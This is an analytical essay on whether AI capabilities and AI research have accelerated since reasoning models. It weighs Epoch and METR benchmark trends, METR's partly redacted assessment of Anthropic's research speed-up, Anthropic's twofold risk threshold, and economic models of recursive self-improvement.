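WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line predicted its scores best. It gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which may be too short to reveal a break in the trend.

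Later scores fit a new steady pace better than continuing acceleration. In data up to the summer of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. The record score rose 13.4 points in the eleven months from OpenAI's o1-mini to GPT-5 and 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or about 15 points a year in both periods. If scores were following a quadratic or exponential curve, the second period should have shown a faster rise, but the margins of error on the newest scores, about three points, could hide a small increase.

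### What else could explain the rise

A different choice of index units can turn a straight line into a gradual bend, but it can't create a sudden break. If $y$ is the index and $z = f(y)$ is any smooth relabelling of it, then

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f'(y)\,\frac{dy}{dt}.$$

The value of $y$ is the same just before and just after a kink, so $f'(y)$ is the same too, and a pace that doubled in the old units also doubled in the new ones. Reasoning and non-reasoning models can also be compared at the same place on the scale. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, scored 137 in September 2024, and the non-reasoning GPT-4.5 scored 138 five months later. But the trend line for reasoning models rises 14 points a year and the line for non-reasoning models rises 6, a difference that arbitrary units can't easily explain.

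Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, which distorts the trend in time horizons. Progress would seem to speed up as models crossed that range, then slow down after they left it. The best models had left it by early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a time horizon of about 50 minutes. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Even the low end of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, implies a doubling time of about four and a half months, so the expected slowdown didn't come.

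A better objection is that the three measures aren't independent. The ECI draws on mathematics and programming tests, METR's tasks are mostly software, and developers train their models for both subjects. The measures speeding up together is therefore weaker evidence than if they were unrelated. This objection casts doubt on whether AI accelerated in general, but not on whether it accelerated at mathematics and programming.

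A program can also check the answers in those subjects, which suits reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for getting problems right. Epoch warned that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check. METR's (2026) findings inside AI companies fit that warning. When progress was easy to verify, agents there completed projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they did much worse when the work needed strategic judgement.

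Reasoning models also use more computation for each answer. Switching to them could explain the one-off jump, and increasing the computation per answer with each new model could explain part of the steeper slope. Reinforcement learning may have given a similar temporary boost, because developers could increase it very quickly while it was a small part of their training budgets. In both cases, progress should slow when spending can no longer grow so fast, much as US productivity growth fell back after 2004. Epoch can't separate these causes, which all arrived within a few months of one another.

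The extra ability is still real for someone who wants the work done, as long as it is affordable. In spring 2026, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimated that an hour-long programming task cost about $0.30 with Anthropic's Claude Code and $30 with a person. At those prices, developers could use much more computation on each answer before a person became cheaper.

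The most serious challenge to the time horizon is that it may not apply to ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and the people it times have never seen the project before. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not change the trend, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence, but it is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a 40-hour horizon can do a week of an employee's job.

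### Was Claude Mythos Preview a jump or a new slope?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. On Anthropic's own capabilities index, the model was about six months of progress ahead of its predecessor. Anthropic calculated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 if the faster trend began with Opus 4.5, and by 4.3 if it began with Opus 4.6. Moving the starting point by one model more than doubles the estimate, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the last data point.

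Todd considered four explanations for Mythos's results. They could be a fluke, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up after falling behind. They could come from an unusually large training run, which would bring gains forward at a rate Anthropic couldn't sustain. Mythos's price was about five times as high, which suggested a model about five times as large. Models might also be learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own mistakes, that help with tasks of any length. Or AI might already be speeding up Anthropic's research. Todd found the first two explanations most plausible, and both imply a one-time jump, while the last two imply a lasting increase in the rate of progress.

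Epoch's data mostly support him. Epoch had not scored Mythos, but outsiders converted Anthropic's figure to Epoch's scale and got about 161, which Todd had heard was slightly too high. A straight line through the records from September 2024 to June 2026 gives about 159.5 for Mythos's date, so Mythos was at most five or six weeks ahead of the field. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 later the same month. Before Mythos, Anthropic had been slightly behind. Its Opus 4.6 scored more than a point below an OpenAI model released on the same day.

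Later models are a better test. Anthropic's two estimates correspond to about 29 and 67 points a year. At those rates, the best score would have risen from 161 to about 166 or 173 by 9 June. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5, and no model in Epoch's table beat it in the next seven weeks.

On Epoch's index, Mythos looks like a one-time jump for Anthropic and hardly a change for the field. Anthropic's index is harder to dismiss, because it probably gives more weight to programming and to long tasks that models carry out on their own. METR later estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

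### Models outgrow the tests

Todd had hoped that METR's time horizon would help settle the matter. He expected Mythos to have a horizon of around 40 hours, based on Anthropic's index, but METR's longest task took 30 hours. METR added Mythos to its chart in May, with a notice that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

Most tasks in the original set took people eight hours or less, and the enlarged set of January 2026 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By the end of February even that set was "nearly saturated", according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the task length at which it would fail half the time is near or beyond the longest tasks in the set, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. This is why the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours.

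Forecasters also underestimated the rise. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, which was already somewhat above the long-run trend. Seven weeks later, when Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts for software had been much too conservative.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

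| Date | Leading model measured | 50% time horizon | Doubling time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes | 7 months, since 2019 |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours | 4.3 months, since 2023 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | 3.6 months |

The three rows use different sets of tasks, so the shrinking doubling times may partly reflect changes in METR's tests. But at the old doubling time of seven months, Opus 4.5's five hours would have grown to only about 16 in a year. A doubling time of 4.3 months gives 34 hours and one of 3.6 months gives about 50, so a 40-hour working week fits the faster pace that began around 2024, with or without a further small speed-up.

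METR also added more open-ended work, and the models did worse on it. In one task, the models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links this gap to the difficulty of using reinforcement learning where success is slow or hard to judge, as in choosing a research direction. No comparable series for such work goes back to 2023, so nobody can say whether progress on it sped up along with progress on other tasks.

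Tests with longer tasks will be harder to build. Someone has to spend weeks on each task to time it, or METR has to guess how long it would take, as it already does for some long tasks. METR (2026) notes that most human projects lasting months require people to work together, whereas its tasks are self-contained. Different reasonable choices of month-long tasks could therefore give quite different trends.

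## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Test scores can rise faster because a company buys more computing power, hires more researchers or finds a better way to train models, with or without help from AI. For recursive improvement, the cause matters as much as the pace, because a speed-up that comes from AI could grow as AI improves, while one that comes from a burst of hiring probably won't. The most detailed outside attempt to measure both the pace and its cause at a single company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can check some of the evidence for the faster pace, but very little of the evidence for AI's share of it.

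### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, headcount, AI usage and the computing power used to train models. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

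METR also saw scores for models that Anthropic had never released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR dated each of these models by when it became available to most Anthropic employees. This partly avoids the problem with release schedules, since a company can use a model for months before releasing it. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

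The scores are on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
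| METR's overall judgement, using all its evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

Anthropic's progress sped up by an estimated factor of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The real uncertainty is wider because, as Brinsa notes, the interval covers only the error in each model's score and leaves out the choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

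The choice of units matters because METR is comparing the average pace over one year with the average over the previous nineteen months, rather than looking for a sudden break. If the index exaggerates the distance between hard and very hard tasks, the newest models will seem to improve faster on average. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes the top of the scale the least certain part.

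According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its later rise isn't real. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with them misleading. The main estimate also depends on the starting period. Anthropic was progressing rather slowly before late 2025, so a return to a normal pace would look like part of the acceleration.

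### The unreleased models

In April, Claude Mythos Preview looked like a one-time jump. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7, released after it, scored only about a point above the pre-Mythos trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could still fit a one-time jump, with the same slope before and after Mythos. He argues that the internal models rule this out because they continue to improve faster than the old trend.

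dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* with both a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. The slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one, or 1.69 times if the new slope started ten weeks after Mythos. The lines are fitted to only a handful of points, and dprkay acknowledges that the whole pattern could be noise. Still, the results suggest that the trend did break, and that part of the 1.9 comes from a jump that won't repeat every year. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached 2 times only recently.

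Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who had doubted Anthropic's fourfold productivity figure in the spring, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result is therefore unlikely to just reflect METR's expectations.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this is very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them, a conclusion that Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists among the main findings. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, and steady growth in an input can't explain why progress sped up.

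More researchers should mean more progress, but by the same test, hiring explains an acceleration only if the research staff is growing faster than it used to. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted. In favor of AI as a cause, a researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

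In October they also voted in informal polls on the company's chat system, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. People had voted with emoji, and programmers have overestimated such gains before. A gain in people's speed can also differ greatly from the gain in the pace of progress.

Better AI comes from more training compute and from better methods, which get more out of the same compute. Suppose compute contributed a share $s$ of the old pace and still grows as before, while methods now improve $k$ times as fast. Then the overall pace, as a multiple of the old one, is

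$$s + (1-s)\,k.$$

To double the overall pace, $k$ has to be 2.5 if $s$ is a third and 3 if $s$ is a half. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) considers this range reasonable. Better methods require both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, by a factor of $u$, then $k = \sqrt{u}$. The table uses $s = 0.4$.

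| Researchers work as if this many times as fast | Methods improve | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 times as fast | 1.1 times as fast |
| 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The first two rows span the likely range of the gain at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. The upper end is close to what Kwa (2026) calculated from the amount of merged code. A gain in that range would have made overall progress 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast, far short of 1.9. So most of the acceleration up to then must have had other causes, unless the estimates of researchers' output were much too low. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview, saying it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified in that model to human research, without significant help from AI.

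METR's 80% is for October, when the models were better and people used them more. Four fifths of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress 1.7 times as fast. For that, researchers would have to be working about 5 times as fast as they would without AI. That is a big rise in the six months since spring, but less than half the 12 times that staff reported in the polls. Cotra thinks the true figure is nearer 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. She points out that this is close to the staff's figure, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because her range before that adjustment was 4 to 9 and she calls the adjusted figure very uncertain.

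Computing power for experiments complicates this further. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but researchers also use a lot of computing power to test ideas that never go into a finished model. In Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, the starting point is that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy them more of it. He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which progress in methods is proportional to

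$$(\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}.$$

If only labour grows, it has to grow 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress. If compute grows by the same factor as labour, doubling both is enough, and labour accounts for only 55% of the speedup. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once the extra compute is counted separately.

Whether the extra compute should count separately from AI's contribution depends on the purpose. If Anthropic bought it because AI had given its researchers more ideas to test, the purchase is an indirect effect of AI. But a company can't keep increasing its compute budget as easily as it can copy software, so the distinction matters for predicting how long the acceleration will last. It is also unclear whether compute for research grew any faster than before. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*,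 assumes that only labour sped up.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment without METR's agreement, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, details of bottlenecks and forecasts, and most of METR's reasons for the 80% figure. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

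METR kept control of its conclusions and could say where one of them depended on hidden evidence, which gives readers some protection against a misleading summary. They still have to trust METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR puts it. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure what to make of it.

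Readers therefore have to ask how independent METR is. It needs companies' goodwill for future access, and it notes that criticising redactions could reduce that goodwill. Anthropic offered a job to one member of the team, who declined, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. METR has still criticised Anthropic. In its May review of the company's February risk report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence for this inadequate, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

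### A late gain from reasoning models

The best rival explanation doesn't require AI to have sped up research. In a reply to METR's assessment, posted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the 2024 break in Epoch's index, when reasoning models arrived, was a break in OpenAI's progress. OpenAI's rate of progress about doubled and it pulled ahead of the field, so the record scores followed its trend. Anthropic's models showed no such break in 2024 but had one of about the same size in late 2025, which is visible in Epoch's public index without AECI or any internal models.

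So each company has sped up once, by a factor of about two. If AI assistance had added a second doubling on top of the gain from reasoning, the best scores should now be rising about four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. nostalgebraist asks why anyone should explain Anthropic's speedup differently, when it could be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

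This fits much of the other evidence. It would explain why the speed-up shrinks to 1.4 when METR includes all developers, since the others had made their gain earlier, and why METR found causes other than AI in late 2025. Davidson also thinks reinforcement learning made progress easier and accounts for some of the recent speed-up, though he credits AI with much of it.

The claim by nostalgebraist that Anthropic came to reasoning a year late is about large-scale training. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length before answering in February 2025, eight months before the break, but that doesn't rule the claim out. A company can release its first reasoning model well before it puts much compute into that kind of training. METR's finding on training compute doesn't settle the matter either, because Anthropic could have moved compute from one kind of training to another while the total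 grew at its usual rate.

We can't infer much from Anthropic keeping up its faster pace for a year, because OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. A slope that kept steepening during 2026 would be more informative, because a single change of training method should produce one break, whereas the effect of AI assistance should grow as the models improve. dprkay's guess of 1.5 times for much of the year and 2 times recently would, if right, favour AI assistance as the explanation, but the data are too sparse to establish it.

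On the public evidence, the late gain from reasoning seems to explain well how Anthropic's acceleration began, but less completely why it was still going in October. METR was able to judge this because, according to the assessment's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic showed it separate figures for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and for the compute that went into each. If reinforcement learning's share of Anthropic's compute rose suddenly in the second half of 2025, nostalgebraist is probably right about that period. Anthropic could publish that share as an index, without absolute amounts, and reveal fairly little.

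### Google and OpenAI as comparisons

If AI assistance speeds up research, it should do so at every company whose researchers rely on it heavily. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

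Google DeepMind's finding is a useful counterexample to the idea that a company must be accelerating because AI writes its code. It doesn't show that Anthropic's acceleration is an illusion, since the two companies use different models and each measures itself on its own index. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind also controls the evidence for its finding.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, then seemed to contradict the report. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be contributing a lot but only keeping progress on its old trend. A lab can also release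 models more often without progressing faster. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than an index, even an unpublished one, and Kavukcuoglu gave no rate to compare with METR's.

OpenAI would be a better comparison for nostalgebraist's argument, because it has already had its gain from reasoning. The late-gain explanation gives no reason to expect OpenAI to speed up a second time, whereas if AI assistance is the cause, OpenAI should show a second break once its researchers use strong agents all day. They seem to have started only recently. According to dprkay's reading of a chart OpenAI published, AI use by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day. The record scores on Epoch's index showed no second break up to the summer, but models from that period could hardly have benefited from the agents yet, so the first fair test will be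 the models of late 2026 and early 2027.

### Pretraining loss

All of these comparisons rely on benchmarks, which fill up and which developers train for. Pretraining offers a measure that has neither problem. In this first and longest stage of training, a model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next piece of a word. Its loss is the average of

$$-\ln p,$$

where $p$ is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. With a fixed method, loss falls along a smooth curve as compute increases, so researchers can work out how much a new method is worth. If it reaches a certain loss with 1 unit of compute, and the old method needed 3 units, the new method multiplies the value of compute by 3. Anthropic has called such improvements "compute multipliers".

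If methods had been improving threefold a year by this measure and then began improving ninefold a year, the growth rate would have doubled, since $\ln 9 = 2 \ln 3$. That would be acceleration in the strict sense, measured in a unit that doesn't depend on the choice of test questions. The comparison has to use the same text for every model and show compute as well as loss, because a chart of loss over time doesn't separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute.

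Pretraining loss could also help separate the two explanations of Anthropic's acceleration. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it can't lower the pretraining loss of the same model. If Anthropic's pretraining methods have been improving faster since late 2025, a late gain from reasoning can't explain that. If they have improved at the old rate while test scores sped up, nostalgebraist's explanation becomes much more likely. But improvements to pretraining take longer to reach a finished model than improvements to later training. dprkay guesses the difference is three to six months, so an effect of AI assistance might show up in pretraining loss last.

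A faster fall in loss could come from AI assistance, hiring or more experiments. To tell these apart, we would need Anthropic to publish how fast its research staff and its compute for experiments grew before and after October 2025. A lower loss also doesn't translate into useful ability at a fixed rate, because a model can get better at predicting text without getting much better at choosing which experiment to run.

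### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, Anthropic reaches it when two conditions hold. First, overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, or Anthropic expects it to be. Second, AI is a plausible cause of the doubling, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

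In a risk report published in August, Anthropic put itself just below this line, saying that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the cybersecurity blog rud.is, observes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, because models had outgrown the company's best tests of research tasks.

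METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Brinsa reports that METR used the private figures to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which is surely right, since no measurement of AI progress can distinguish 1.97 from 2.

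In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence, thinks Anthropic has crossed it.

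Her reading is reasonable if the second condition requires only that AI be a plausible main cause. If AI alone has to double the pace, METR's central figures fall short, because AI's 80% share of the acceleration would bring the pace to only about 1.7 times the old one. The first condition compares today's progress with the fastest rate Anthropic sustained in the past, but METR used the average of a period that included a slow stretch. A faster baseline would lower the estimate further below 2, but a somewhat different assumption about task difficulty would raise it well above 2.

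## Whether faster AI research would feed on itself

If AI has made Anthropic's research twice as fast, the pace could fall back to where it was, stay at the new level or keep rising. The idea that it would keep rising goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could also design better machines than people can, since design is intellectual work. He concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote Good but don't accept that an explosion is certain. Each machine would be a better designer than the last, but it would face a harder problem because its predecessors had made the easy improvements.

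### When progress speeds up and when it fizzles out

Economists usually model research with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for technology in general:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,L^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is the level of AI software, which doubles when training a model of the same ability takes half as much computing power. $L$ is the amount of research labour and $c$ is a constant. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's model of explosive growth, $\lambda$ measures how much extra research effort helps, and $\beta$ (their $\phi$) measures how much harder new ideas become to find. With a fixed number of researchers and a $\beta$ of 1, each doubling of $A$ takes twice as long as the one before. AI companies have so far avoided this slowdown by hiring more people and buying more computers.

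If AI did all the research, better software would add researchers without hiring. Doubling the software's efficiency would let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so $L$ would grow in proportion to $A$. The growth rate of $A$ would be proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, and each doubling would take $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the last. The table assumes that $\beta$ is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months.

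| $\lambda$ | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 4 years |
| 1 | Equally long | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 6 weeks |

In the last row growth is hyperbolic, and the formula reaches infinity after just under four years. $\lambda$ is unlikely to be above 1, because people working on the same problem duplicate some of each other's work. But progress speeds up whenever $\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1, and $\beta$ may be well below 1 too.

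At present AI only helps with research, and under the same equation that help could raise the growth rate only temporarily. Suppose a company's staff and software have both been growing steadily, and AI then makes every researcher three times as productive but never improves on that. Progress jumps at first, but the company also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Growth therefore drifts back to its old rate, with the software permanently ahead of its old schedule, which is called a level shift.

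If AI's help grows as the software improves, the gain in speed can last. Let each doubling of $A$ multiply researchers' productivity by $2^{\theta}$. As long as $\theta\lambda/\beta$ is below 1, the pace settles at

$$\frac{1}{1-\theta\lambda/\beta}$$

times the old one. If $\lambda/\beta$ is 1 and $\theta$ is 0.5, the pace doubles and then stays there. Only when $\theta\lambda/\beta$ reaches 1 does the pace keep rising without limit. A doubled pace like the one METR estimates for Anthropic is therefore what a loop half as strong as Good's would produce, even if AI caused all of it.

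### Computers that helped design computers

The chip industry had a feedback loop like this for decades. Engineers used computers to design the next generation of chips, since nobody could lay out millions of transistors by hand. Yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, not faster. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates that keeping up this pace took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

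Ideas for better chips got harder to find, but apparently not too quickly for the loop to take off. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings. So $\lambda/\beta$ is about 5, far above the 1 that an explosion requires. The true figure is probably lower, because the 18-fold rise doesn't fully count how much more each engineer could do with better design software. If computers had made engineers 100 times as productive, effort would have doubled almost 11 times, and the ratio would be about 2.

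The chip industry had no way to turn faster computers into more engineers. Design software took over some tasks, but people still had to do the rest, and each new generation of chips needed a new factory. Moore's law is good evidence that a technology can help improve itself for half a century without accelerating. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if the technology could do *all* of the research.

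Some parts of AI research are already close to that point. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the same small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it run three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast. Anthropic also collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had chosen a poor next step, and asked models what they would do instead. An AI judge preferred Mythos Preview's choice to the person's 64% of the time, though using only poor human choices favors the model. Anthropic also says that models are still much worse than people at deciding which goals to pursue.

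Rapid gains on one part of the work can also end abruptly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency, which nobody can improve more than twofold. Similarly, if training has two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves. They therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until it is limited by the parts that AI can't improve.

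### Estimates of the returns to research

If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, $\lambda/\beta$ is software's growth rate divided by that of research effort, or the number of times software doubles for each doubling of effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI software gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07.

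He compares this with earlier estimates. One comes from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a 2025 Forethought study by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden. Two more come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 Epoch AI article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. Ege Erdil and colleagues had also studied chess programs in 2024.

| Software | Estimate by | Central value of $\lambda/\beta$ | Range |
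|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Mostly language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are a little above 1, but only one of the ranges rules out the acceleration fizzling out. The main difficulty is measuring software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates for language models that range from threefold to tenfold a year, a difference that can move the ratio from one side of 1 to the other. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the data are too weak to settle the question and that AI companies should run experiments instead.

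Tadepalli also argues that a single ratio isn't enough, because no number of first-year students adds up to one outstanding researcher. In his model, AI has to learn to do new research tasks and also get cheaper at the old ones. If it only gets cheaper, the tasks left to humans limit progress, and if it only gets more capable, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

He estimates the gain in capability from METR's time horizons and task lengths, which imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research people still do. At that rate, capability grows easily fast enough for progress to explode, and efficiency is the likelier obstacle. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, progress exploded in 49% of cases. That share depends on the ranges he chose, so he warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. Progress never exploded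 in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency gains, but it exploded in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Inferring how much research is automated from task lengths is the least reliable step, because METR's tasks are self-contained and much of research isn't.

### The limit set by computing power

Researchers have to test their ideas, and better software can't create more chips to test them on. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments.

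*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) builds this limit into the research equation by splitting effort into thinking, $C$, and physical inputs, $P$:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,\big(C^{\gamma}P^{1-\gamma}\big)^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

If better software increases only the thinking that goes into research, and not the other inputs, the returns shrink from $\lambda/\beta$ to $\gamma\lambda/\beta$. The paper sets $\gamma$ at 0.7 for research in general, based on the share of American research spending that goes to labour. Ryan Greenblatt's formula for AI research gives labour a weight of 0.55. With that weight, Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 drops to 0.59, and Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models drops to 1.04. On these figures, software alone would barely sustain an explosion in the most favourable case.

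Even this version assumes that enough extra thinking can make up for scarce chips. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested that assumption in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative cost of researchers and computing power. If companies readily switch to whichever gets cheaper, one can replace the other. Their first model found that labour and computing power were good substitutes. Their second accounted for the growing size of experiments on the largest AI models, and put the elasticity of substitution close to zero. In that case, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to run. They had too little data to tell which model was right.

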